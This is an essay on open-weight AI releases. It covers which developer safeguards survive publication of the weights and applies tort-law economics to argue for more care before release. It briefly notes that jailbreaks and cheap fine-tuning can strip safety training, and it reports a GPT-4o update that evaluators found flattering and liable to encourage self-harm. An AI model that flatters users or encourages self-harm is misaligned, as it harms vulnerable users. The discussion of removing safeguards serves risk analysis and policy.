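# Open-Weight AI Release and the Precautions a Developer Must Take Before It Loses Control

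## What a developer gives up when it publishes model weights

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an artificial intelligence model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what output it produces for a given input. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the consequences of publishing them. Other people can adapt the model in ways the developer never planned. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can run the model on their own or rented computers without sending the developer any data.

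Instead of publishing the weights, a developer can keep them on its own servers and offer a hosted model. Users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Each request passes through machines the developer runs, so the developer can log it, block it, close the account behind it or replace the model overnight.

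Much of the difference in risk comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, new dataset. A developer might fine-tune a model to improve its handling of a particular language, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. NTIA noted that customising a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen.

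*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. The term "open source", often used for these models, therefore overstates what most developers share. The omissions matter little for control, because the weights are enough to run a model and to change it.

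### The developer's controls, in order of time

A developer has several opportunities to reduce the harm a model may do, from choosing its training data to retiring it. Publishing the weights affects some of these opportunities much more than others.

| Control | When the developer uses it | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Before training | Lasts, though users can supply information that the model lacks |
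| Safety training | Late in training | Travels with the weights, but others can remove it |
| Testing | Before release | The findings remain; the developer can no longer act on them for copies already downloaded |
| Choice of release channel | At release | Nothing: publication uses it up |
| User checks | When granting access | Lost to the developer; platforms can run their own |
| Filters and monitoring | During use | Lost as a requirement; users can switch off any filter supplied |
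| Patching | When a flaw appears | The developer can offer a new version, which nobody has to install |
| Withdrawal | When the risk proves too high | Lost; ending downloads only slows the spread |

Whether a safeguard lasts after release depends largely on where it is applied. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes safeguards built into a model from tools added around it and from procedures such as user checks. Only the safeguards built into the model are included in the released file. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data appears to last best, because a later user cannot reactivate a capability the model never formed. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a user can still supply the missing information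 in a prompt or through a search tool. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is also stored in the weights, but others can remove it, often cheaply.

Testing a model does not change its weights. Its value lies in informing decisions, above all whether to publish the model and through which channel. The options range from API access only, to downloads for vetted researchers, to weights on a public site. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek now assesses its open weights and its online service separately, because the guardrails on its servers are not released with the weights. Before publishing a model, the company tests it without those guardrails.

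Hosted developers rely most on controls that operate while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran Fable 5, a powerful hosted model, behind safeguards against misuse for hacking, monitored for attempts to get around them, and kept customer data for 30 days to study such attempts and respond. None of this carries over to an open release. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to a general one for frontier models, in which the measures for models of medium risk are identity checks on users, restrictions on what passes through the API, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. All three work only if users reach the model through the developer. A developer can still publish filters alongside the weights, and UK AISI considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated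 misuse, but anyone who runs the model can disable them. For monitoring, the developer must rely on indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems or altered copies that turn up on public sites.

Controls on hosted models also fail. Users find "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and some have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that hosted developers sell. Anthropic, itself a hosted developer, suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A hosted developer still has a chance to respond after each failure, but it loses that chance if it publishes the weights.

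### Why an open model cannot be closed again

Publishing a model's weights limits how a developer can fix faults, as two OpenAI releases show. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It did not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. Users were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had been found in it, OpenAI could only have posted a corrected file and hoped that people would switch.

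A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to withdraw the model, because no order can disable copies already on private machines. Anthropic was able to withdraw and later restore Fable 5, a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people but whose weights it had not published. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and so disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. About two weeks later, it restored global access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

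A developer that has withheld its weights can easily publish them later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Z.AI, another Chinese developer and a co-author of the framework by Tse and colleagues, moved more slowly with GLM-5.3. According to the framework, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and it released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped at any stage before releasing the weights.

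A developer that publishes a model's weights too soon cannot undo the mistake by withdrawing them, because others may already have copies. Waiting too long also does harm, since it deprives people of a useful model for some weeks or months, but the developer can end the delay whenever it chooses.

A developer still has some ways to limit a model's spread and use after publishing its weights. Pulling the official download can slow the spread, as UK AISI observes, and releasing a safer replacement can make a bad model obsolete sooner. NTIA reasoned that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how far legal measures such as takedown requests can contain them. Small models fit on hardware that nobody oversees. Someone determined to distribute a model can get around most of these limits. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its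 Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could halt the copying.

### The people who come after, and the people who get hurt

Several other parties, called downstream actors, may handle a model between its release and an eventual harm. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, GitHub or the Chinese site ModelScope, stores the weights and makes them easy to find. A modifier fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model, and often uploads the result for others. A product builder puts the model, or a modified version of it, into an application. The user may be a customer of that application or may run the weights directly. One person or firm can fill more than one of these roles.

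People who download model weights vary greatly in what they can do with them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors whose resources rival those of a developer. The largest models are expensive to run and fine-tune, so direct tampering with them is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. This offers only limited protection, because a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for people with no particular skill to download.

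Some users weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened while users were fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. Other users ignore the rules deliberately. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but enforcing it against strangers is difficult. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway. Models are often modified and re-uploaded across national borders, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable when something goes wrong.

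The people harmed by a modified open-weight model often have no connection to its developer or to anyone who modified or used it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A child whose likeness appears in such an image never agreed to a licence or chose a product, and neither did a company whose network an attacker breaks into with the help of a modified model. These victims have no contract through which to demand care from the developer, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer model.

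### Benefits of openness

The same loss of control also brings benefits. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights themselves, which an API does not provide, and outsiders who hold the weights can check a developer's claims. A hospital or a bank can run a model on its own premises and keep confidential records there. Open models also put pressure on prices. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes them as cheaper rivals to closed models and says customers can host them themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by UK AISI, placed the leading open models only some months behind the closed ones. It found that the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Security teams can adapt an open model to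 their own systems and use it to find flaws before attackers do. Because a release is irreversible, no provider can change or discontinue a model that a user already holds, an assurance that Fable 5's customers lacked in June 2026. These benefits should be weighed against marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. NTIA used that measure in 2024 and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later.

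### Negligence when precaution has a deadline

Negligence is the branch of law that most directly concerns carelessness towards strangers. A person is negligent if they take less care than the law requires and thereby harm someone whom that care would have protected. Lawyers call the required level due care. A developer that falls short of it may have to pay for the harm its shortfall caused, but a developer that took due care is not negligent merely because harm followed. Due care does not require every conceivable precaution, because tests take time and money, filtering may discard harmless material along with the dangerous, and holding a model back withholds its benefits.

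A developer that hosts its model can take precautions throughout the model's life. If testers miss a flaw, monitoring may reveal it, and the developer can then patch it. When a developer publishes the weights, nearly all the precautions it can take come before release. After release, platforms can still take down modified copies, product builders can add filters, and users can decline to misuse the model. Some will do so, but others will be careless, malicious, or beyond the reach of any court.

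Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harm as an open question when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. One could hold only the person who did the harm responsible, since that person made the final choice, or only the developer, since the release made that choice possible. Either answer excuses a party that could have prevented the harm, perhaps with little effort. If the release decision is the developer's last real opportunity to prevent harm, how much must it do before release, and how much may it leave to others?

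## How accident economics divides precaution between a first and a second mover

Accident economics has long examined how to divide precaution between two parties who could each prevent the same harm. Economists look for the division that minimizes the combined cost of the precautions and the harm that still occurs. On this view, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Anderson recounts in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection in the Economic Analysis of Tort* how Judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea in algebra in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under Hand's formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times the loss.

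The standard economic model assumes that both parties choose their precautions at the same time. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) gives an example in which care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2, and an accident would cost the victim 100. The probability of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. Expected total costs are lowest, at 11, when both take care. Under a negligence rule the injurer pays only if it was careless, so it spends 3 on care to avoid expected liability of 12 or 15. The victim then bears any loss and takes care as well, because this cuts its expected costs from 10 to 8. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays even if it was careful, leads to the same result if a defence of contributory negligence prevents a careless victim from recovering anything.

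When both parties choose at the same time, then, quite different rules can produce the same amount of care, but this is no longer true when one party acts first and the other responds. A developer that publishes weights is a first mover, and the people who handle the weights afterwards are second movers.

### An accident in two stages

The economist Steven Shavell analysed sequential care in a 1982 working paper, *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, and then in a 1983 journal article. The working paper studies accidents in which the second party responds to what the first did and the first takes that response into account. Many of these accidents have two stages. The first party decides whether to take care, which lowers the chance that a dangerous condition arises. If it does arise, the second party decides whether to take care, which lowers the chance that the condition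 leads to an accident. If no danger arises, the second party doesn't need to take care.

Suppose care costs the first party 10 and cuts the chance of danger from 0.20 to 0.10. If a danger arises, the second party can spend 200 on care, which cuts the chance of an accident from 0.50 to zero. An accident causes a loss of 1,000.

| First party | Second party | Expected cost of care and accidents | Total |
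|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10 + (0.10 × 200) | 30 |
| Careful | Careless | 10 + (0.10 × 0.50 × 1,000) | 60 |
| Careless | Careful | 0.20 × 200 | 40 |
| Careless | Careless | 0.20 × 0.50 × 1,000 | 100 |

Both parties should therefore take care. Once a danger exists, the second party should spend 200 to remove an expected loss of 500, whatever the first party did earlier. The first party's 10 is well spent even if the second party always takes care and so prevents every accident, because it halves the number of occasions on which the second party must spend 200, an expected saving of 20. But that saving goes to the second party, so the first party has no reason of its own to pay for it.

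### What each party does under four rules

Shavell considers accidents in which the victim moves first and accidents in which the injurer does. With the figures above, the two kinds of accident have different outcomes under each of four rules: strict liability and negligence, each with or without the contributory-negligence defence.

When the owner of a truck leaves it standing on a highway and another driver hits it from behind, the owner is the victim and moved first, and the other driver is the injurer. Without the defence, the oncoming driver faces an expected bill of 500 for doing nothing, and so spends 200 to avoid the collision. Under strict liability, this prevents an accident the driver would have to pay for; under negligence, it also counts as due care. The owner can foresee that the other driver will avoid the accident, so the owner has nothing to gain from spending 10 to park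 safely and doesn't do it. The total cost is 40.

Under the defence, an owner who parked carelessly can no longer recover, so the oncoming driver has no financial reason to spend 200 on protecting the truck. The owner therefore parks safely, paying 10 for care rather than bearing an expected loss of 100. The oncoming driver, who would have to pay a careful owner, takes care too, and the total cost falls to 30.

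A manufacturer that designs a product before a customer uses it is an injurer that moves first. Under strict liability without the defence, the customer recovers the whole loss whether or not they take care, so they have no reason to spend 200 on avoiding it. (This assumes that money fully makes up for the harm, which is rarely true of a serious injury.) The manufacturer spends 10 to reduce its expected damages from 100 to 50, for a total of 60. Adding the defence, to either strict liability or negligence, makes the customer's claim depend on their own care. The customer then takes care whenever a danger arises, so the manufacturer expects no accidents or claims and doesn't spend the 10. The total is 40, the expected cost of the customer's care.

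Only a negligence rule without the defence leads both of them to take care. If the manufacturer was careless, the customer can recover damages and so takes no precautions. If the manufacturer was careful, the customer has no claim and spends 200 to avoid an expected loss of 500. The manufacturer therefore spends 10 on care to avoid 100 in expected damages.

| Rule | Victim moves first | Injurer moves first |
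|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Only the injurer takes care: 40 | Only the injurer takes care: 60 |
| Strict liability with the defence | Both take care: 30 | Only the victim takes care: 40 |
| Negligence | Only the injurer takes care: 40 | Both take care: 30 |
| Negligence with the defence | Both take care: 30 | Only the victim takes care: 40 |

The defence helps when the victim moves first, because it makes the victim bear the loss for starting the danger. It does damage when the injurer moves first, because it puts the whole burden on the victim and lets the injurer rely on the victim's caution. Under Shavell's general principle, which covers both cases, a liability rule produces the best behaviour if it leads the second party to act properly if and only if the first party did.

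The principle relies on the uncomfortable threat that the second party will do nothing if the first has been careless, even though spending 200 at that point would remove an expected loss of 500. In the basic model the threat causes no loss, because every first mover responds to it by taking care and nobody has to carry it out.

### First movers who ignore the law

Shavell notes that the principle may fail in extensions of the basic model, for instance when some people do not respond to the rule at all. Suppose that victims move first and that 20% of them ignore the risk whatever the law says. With the contributory-negligence defence, the other 80% take care and so do the injurers they meet, at a cost of 30. The careless 20% meet injurers who would owe them nothing and so take no care, at a cost of 100. The average cost is 44. Without the defence, no victim takes care but every injurer does,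 and the cost is 40. On these figures, the rule that satisfied the principle becomes the more expensive one once more than one first mover in seven ignores the law.

Neither rule gets the best result available. The average cost would be only 32 if the responsive 80% took care and the second party always did too. With the defence, the second party does not take care when the first party fails to, but without it the first party never takes care.

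The gain from dropping the defence depends on second movers responding to the law. If none of them ever takes care, the average cost in the example is 68 with the defence and 100 without it, because any care must then come from the first mover. If one in five first movers is careless regardless of the law, dropping the defence changes from a 4-point advantage to a disadvantage when more than about one in nine second movers is also careless regardless of the law.

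According to Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, economists hold that a prudent person may assume that everyone else will take due care, while lawyers expect a prudent person to know that some people will be negligent. Cirace argues that the lawyers are generally right when the model includes uncertainty and parties who act in turn. The first mover has the advantage if the second knows that the first has been careless, because the first can leave the second to deal with the danger. But if the first mover can foresee that the second may be careless, it is at a disadvantage because it must guard against that carelessness as well.

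Making the first mover guard against other people's mistakes can make those people less careful. Visscher points out that if a manufacturer must design for misuse, a consumer can take less care and rely on the manufacturer instead. Visscher accepts such a duty where the weaker party would find it very hard to take care, as small children do in traffic, but objects to it where people could have taken proper care and chose not to. The objection assumes that liability, or the fear of bearing the loss, would have made those people more careful, so it is much weaker against a duty to anticipate people whom no rule influences.

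### Charging the first party for the second party's care

The same dilemma appears in an old example about a railway whose engines throw sparks onto a farmer's crops. Suppose the cheapest solution is for the railway to buy spark-free engines, but it has not, and the farmer could now limit the damage by leaving a gap between the crops and the track. Anderson describes the court's difficulty as a conflict between the long run and the short run. If the court holds the railway liable for its choice of engine, the farmer expects compensation and leaves no gap. If the court takes the engine as given and considers only what the farmer did, the farmer leaves a gap and the railway keeps using the old engines.

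To get around this problem, Mark Grady, whose work Anderson discusses, suggested that courts make the second party's duty depend on whether the first party's negligence was deliberate. If a railway chose to run trains without spark protection, a farmer would not have to take extra precautions to make up for it, because excusing the railway would reward strategic behavior. If the first party was absent-minded, strategy is less of a concern, and a court can ask the second party to react. Anderson doubts that any general theory can settle which precautions a court should examine, and thinks the best combination of rules depends on facts about each kind of accident.

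In *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (1981), Donald Wittman proposed charging a party for the burden it shifts to the other. Under "marginal cost liability", as Visscher explains it, a victim who moves first and is careless must pay for the extra care this forces on the injurer and bear any loss that occurs despite that care. If the injurer fails to take the extra care, the injurer pays for the accident. The second party therefore has a reason to take care whether or not the first did, and the first can no longer save money by leaving precautions to the second.

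The two-stage example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a careless first party must refund the 200 whenever the second party has to spend it. Carelessness then has an expected cost of 40, while care costs 10, so anyone who responds to incentives takes care. The second party also takes care, because it is sure of its refund and liable for the accident if it does nothing. The total expected cost is 30 if everyone responds to incentives, and 32 if 20% of first movers are careless regardless. Neither version of the contributory-negligence rule could get the total as low as 32 with those careless first movers.

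The money is hard to collect because a driver who brakes in time has suffered no injury, so a court that awards damages for losses has nothing to award. Wittman therefore relied partly on fines. A fine for speeding or for leaving a vehicle in the road punishes the conduct whether or not anyone is hurt, and the state can base the amount on the extra care that the conduct requires of other people. Visscher considers fines a real solution only where the victim moves first and the law can punish the careless act.

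Where charging for the shifted care is impossible, Visscher suggests that comparative negligence, which divides the loss according to fault, "might be a good alternative". A careless first mover loses part or all of its compensation, while a second mover who ignored an easy chance to prevent the harm bears a large share of the loss. Wittman had rejected this approach because a fraction of the loss may be too small to make either party careful, or large enough to influence only one of them. Visscher's defence of it depends on courts weighing the two faults reasonably well.

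### When neither party knows who could act more cheaply

Another approach, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, puts the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident most cheaply. This fits cases in which one party's care is enough, so a second precaution would be wasted. A court can sometimes work out afterwards whose precaution was cheaper, but the parties have to decide beforehand, often without knowing each other's costs.

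*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models an accident that either of two parties can prevent alone. Each party knows its own cost of care and the range of costs the other might have, but not the other's actual cost. The paper shows that this gap in knowledge leads both parties to take too little care. The model applies to an injurer and a victim, and also to two injurers whose victim can do nothing to prevent the accident. The second case is closer to the position of most people harmed by a modified open-weight model.

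Under the least-cost-avoider rule, a party that takes no care pays for an accident only if the other party also took none and the court finds that the other's care would have cost more. Each party therefore discounts the loss twice when deciding whether to take care, and ignores that its own care would protect the other from liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the result a "tragedy of common safety", by analogy with a shared pasture that every herder overuses.

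Suppose the loss is 1,000 and each party's cost of care is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. If the parties choose at the same time and the law treats them alike, each should take care whenever its cost is 500 or less. Under the least-cost-avoider rule, each takes care only when its cost is about 382 or less, and the chance that neither acts rises from 25% to about 38%. Splitting the loss equally regardless of fault is even worse, because each party then takes care only when its cost is about 333 or less.

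Under the least-cost-avoider rule, neither party takes care in roughly 29% of cases, even when the second party can see whether the first did. No accidents need happen, because the second party's cost is never more than the loss, so it should act whenever the first did not, and only then. The first party should take care whenever its own cost is below the second party's average cost, which is 500 here. Under the rule, it does so only when its cost is below about 293, because it counts on the second party to step in. The second party infers from the first's inaction that care was probably expensive for the first, and so becomes more willing to act itself, but only up to a cost of about 586.

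The last-clear-chance rule, which dates in English law to *Davies v Mann* (1842), puts the whole loss on the party with the final opportunity to prevent it. In this model the rule eliminates accidents, because the second party always takes care. But it is wasteful, because the first party never takes care, even when doing so would cost almost nothing. The expected cost of prevention is 500, compared with 375 if the first party took care whenever it should. An ordinary negligence rule has a similar defect, because the first party can safely neglect precautions if due care requires the second party to make up for that failure.

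In other settings, sharing the loss may be the best arrangement. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) reaches this conclusion by reconsidering the principle that the cheapest avoider should bear the loss, taking account of how much risky activity people undertake and how well they can bear risk. The paper deals with the loss left over after the law has dealt with fault, so sharing that loss does not remove the temptation to wait for someone else to take care.

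Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find two remedies for that temptation. One is a rule related to Wittman's, under which a first party that took no precautions reimburses the second for its spending on care, while the second is liable for any accident. They apply it to whichever party moves first, so it could bind a manufacturer as well as a careless victim. It produces the best available result in their model, but courts would have to assess the cost of precautions in cases where no accident happened. The two think this is feasible for some industrial accidents and rescues but very difficult for ordinary accidents.

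The other remedy is a fine for failing to take care, whether or not harm follows. With the costs assumed here, the first party's fine would be 500, the average cost of the care it leaves to the second. A party can avoid the fine only by taking care itself, so it gains nothing by waiting for the other to act. The regulator needs a good estimate of the range of costs on both sides to set the fine, but it does not need to know what care would have cost a particular party, only whether that party took it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they are describing an ideal regulator, free of problems such as capture by private interests.

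## Why losing later control raises the care owed before release

An open-weight release involves three parties, whereas Shavell's two-stage example had two. The developer first decides whether to build in a safeguard, and downstream actors make their choices after they have the weights. The victim is a stranger who can do nothing to prevent the harm, so the defence of contributory negligence does not apply.

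The figures in this section adapt Shavell's example to these three parties for illustration and do not estimate the danger of any real model. The probabilities and costs are the same as before. A dangerous condition now means that someone is running the model in a form that could help cause serious harm. A safeguard applied before release lowers the chance of this from 0.20 to 0.10. If this condition arises, a downstream actor can remove the danger by spending 200 on precautions, such as filters or human supervision. Otherwise, the victim has a 0.50 chance of losing 1,000.

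Now suppose that a share of downstream actors, m, never take care. Some are malicious, some are careless, and others are judgment-proof, meaning that liability does not deter them because they could not pay damages or because nobody could identify or sue them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that earlier writers used one label for both problems, and propose separating them. A small company with a popular application may be easy to find but unable to pay, while a wealthy criminal group may be impossible to find.

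A dangerous condition costs 200 if it reaches an actor who takes care, which is the cost of the care, and 500 if it reaches one who does not, which is the expected loss. If m is the share of downstream actors who do not take care, the average cost is 200(1 − m) + 500m, or 200 + 300m. The safeguard lowers the chance of a dangerous condition by 0.10, so the developer should spend at most a tenth of this average on it, or 20 + 30m. That limit is 20 if everyone downstream takes care, 35 if half of them do, and 50 if none of them do.

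These figures understate the risk from malicious users because they assign the same 0.50 chance of causing harm to someone who intends it and someone who is merely careless. If the careless half were all malicious and succeeded nine times out of ten, the ceiling would be 55.

### The same safeguard in an open and a hosted release

A hosted developer can respond to a dangerous condition after it appears. Suppose it spends 50 per condition on monitoring and response, and this stops 90% of conditions before any downstream actor has to deal with them. Each condition then costs 50 plus a tenth of 200 + 300m, or 70 + 30m. The safeguard still prevents the same number of dangerous conditions, but each would have cost much less, so the safeguard is worth only 7 + 3m.

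If half of the downstream actors take no care, the safeguard is worth 35 in an open release and 8.5 in a hosted one. A safeguard that costs 30 therefore passes the test for the open release but fails it for the hosted one, even though the models are identical and equally likely to become dangerous.

| Expected cost of care and accidents, m = 0.5 | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
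| Open release | 70 | 30 + 35 = 65 |
| Hosted release | 17 | 30 + 8.5 = 38.5 |

The hosted developer is excused from adding the safeguard only because its later controls work. If monitoring stopped fewer than about 29% of dangerous conditions, the safeguard would be worth its cost in the hosted release too. A company that keeps its weights private but barely monitors how customers use the model therefore has little claim to a lower standard of care before launch.

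Later control also lets a developer address dangers that testing missed. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release, so even a diligent developer may publish a model without knowing everything it can do.

The table also shows how much danger remains even with the safeguard. An open release with the safeguard costs 65 and a hosted release without it costs 17, so publishing the weights makes sense only if the benefits of openness are worth more than the difference of 48. They may well be. But most of the benefits and costs go to people other than the developer, so the developer's own finances are a poor guide to either.

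Economic work on openness can leave out harm to third parties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game in which a developer decides how open to make its model and another company then fine-tunes it. The two share revenue, and the developer gains reputation from openness and pays a penalty if its model is too closed to count as open source. In this game, a developer with a stronger model generally prefers to keep it closed because it can earn more by selling access. The game doesn't include losses to anyone outside the two companies, so it can explain why a company would publish or withhold its weights but not how much care the company owes to other people.

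### What liability would lead the developer to do

Whether a developer spends 30 on a safeguard that would save society 35 depends on what the developer would otherwise have to pay. Suppose again that half of the downstream actors take no care, and that the other half do because they remain liable for their own carelessness. Only the careless half then cause accidents. Without the safeguard, the chance of an accident is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.05, and the expected loss is 50. The safeguard cuts the expected loss to 25.

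Under a negligence rule that treats the safeguard as due care, a developer that adopts it pays 30 and owes nothing for any accident that still occurs. A developer that omits it expects to bear some share of an expected loss of 50, so it adopts the safeguard only if that share is above 60%.

That condition is hard to meet when someone else also did wrong. Suppose the court blames the developer and the misuser equally and makes each pay only its own half. The safeguard then costs the developer 30 but saves it only 25, so the developer leaves it out. An equal split here removes the developer's reason to take care beforehand, though it may look fair after the event. If nobody can find the misuser, the victim also goes without the other half.

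Strict liability for accidents alone wouldn't lead the developer to adopt the safeguard, even though the developer would pay for every accident whether or not it had been careful. It would expect to pay 50 without the safeguard and 55 with it (30 for the safeguard and 25 for the remaining accidents). Those figures leave out the 10 that the safeguard would save careful downstream actors on their own precautions. Nobody can claim that 10 from the developer, because no accident happens in those actors' hands.

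| Rule, m = 0.5 | Developer's cost without the safeguard | Developer's cost with it | Does it adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, developer bears the whole loss | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Negligence, developer bears half the loss | 25 | 30 | No |
| Strict liability for accidents | 50 | 55 | No |
| Strict liability plus a charge for others' care | 70 | 65 | Yes |

The charge in the last row is a version of Wittman's proposal to make a first mover pay for the precautions it forces on others. Collecting it would be no easier here than on the roads, because a court would have to add up the cost of filters and staff at thousands of companies where nothing went wrong.

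Making the developer pay instead of downstream actors would not help either. If careful actors no longer faced any liability, they would have no financial reason to spend 200, and every dangerous condition would cost 500. The developer would then adopt the safeguard, because 80 is less than 100, but the total cost would be 80 rather than 65. Downstream actors who respond to liability should therefore stay liable even when the developer is too.

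Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) reaches a related conclusion about injurers who act independently. If they divide the loss under strict liability, each faces only part of it and takes too little care. Under negligence, each faces the whole loss if it alone is careless. That threat makes negligence the better rule in Shavell's analysis, but it weakens when some of the others will never be careful and a court reduces the developer's liability because of their fault.

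The comparison of 30 with 50 also depends on how courts treat causation. It assumes that a developer without the safeguard pays for every accident that follows. Shavell makes a similar assumption in the survey, mainly because courts often cannot tell how much harm would have occurred with due care. A court that could tell would hold the developer liable only for the accidents the safeguard would have prevented. Those accidents account for a loss of 25, so the developer would omit the safeguard even if it bore that entire loss.

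The result is worse if the court has only probabilities as evidence of causation. Under the traditional rule, as Shavell describes it, a defendant is liable only if the chance that it caused the harm exceeds 50%. If a safeguard would have halved the danger, the chance that it would have prevented any given accident is exactly 50%, so the developer would pay nothing. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. That would bring the developer's expected payment back to 25, which is still less than 30.

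The survey also discusses vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another directly caused, as employers do for their employees. One reason for it is that the person who caused the harm may be unable to pay. It works best where the party that pays can influence the risk. Shavell gives the example of an employer that buys a tanker truck with a double-walled container before sending a driver out with hazardous waste. The employer reduces the harm from a driver's mistake without controlling the driver at the time. Although an open-weight developer has no employee to train or account to close, a durable safeguard inside the weights would do much the same, and only the developer can fit it to every copy.

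### When the developer could not pay either

Making the developer liable has little effect if the harm could exceed everything it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It may take too little care, and may also take on a dangerous activity that it would avoid if it had to pay for the consequences. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

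In the illustration, a developer that expects to be held liable for the whole loss but has assets of only 500 compares 30 with 25 and omits the safeguard, just as it would if it owed half the loss and could pay in full. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay even the original sum.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because an injurer who takes due care escapes liability completely under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. With assets of 700, the developer in the illustration would still pay 30 for the safeguard under negligence, to avoid an expected bill of 35. Under strict liability, it would pay at most 17.5. But once assets are low enough, negligence also fails to induce due care, and the injurer behaves as it would under strict liability.

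A small chance of being sued has a similar effect. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines the two problems by multiplying the chance of a suit by the harm or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller. A developer with assets of 800 and a 70% chance of being sued therefore behaves as if an accident would cost it 560. It needs at least 600 at stake to adopt the safeguard, so it would do so with either problem alone but not with both.

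A developer that releases open weights may be unable to pay for the harm that follows, and it may never be sued. A single modified copy could contribute to a cyberattack or an epidemic that costs more than the developer is worth, and some capable models come from small firms or research groups with few assets. A large company could also release a model through a subsidiary that owns very little. Suits may be rare because no server log records which model an attacker used. Even if the victim suspects a particular model, the attacker may have modified it, combined it with other tools and deleted it.

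One remedy Shavell considers besides regulation is compulsory liability insurance, which works well if insurers can observe how careful a customer is and set the premium accordingly. An open release has one advantage here, because the developer takes almost all its precautions before publishing the weights, and an insurer could inspect those precautions before agreeing to cover the release. But if insurers cannot judge the precautions, compulsory insurance can make matters worse. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. Because the policy protects its own assets, the utility may spend less on inspections and staff training that do not affect its premium.

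A state could also require parties to own a minimum amount of assets before they engage in the activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, acknowledges that this may exclude people who have few assets but would do something worthwhile. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A requirement to own $2 million would exclude operators who could easily cover the expected losses. Applied to open weights, the same requirement would favour the largest developers and shut out universities, regardless of the safeguards each had used.

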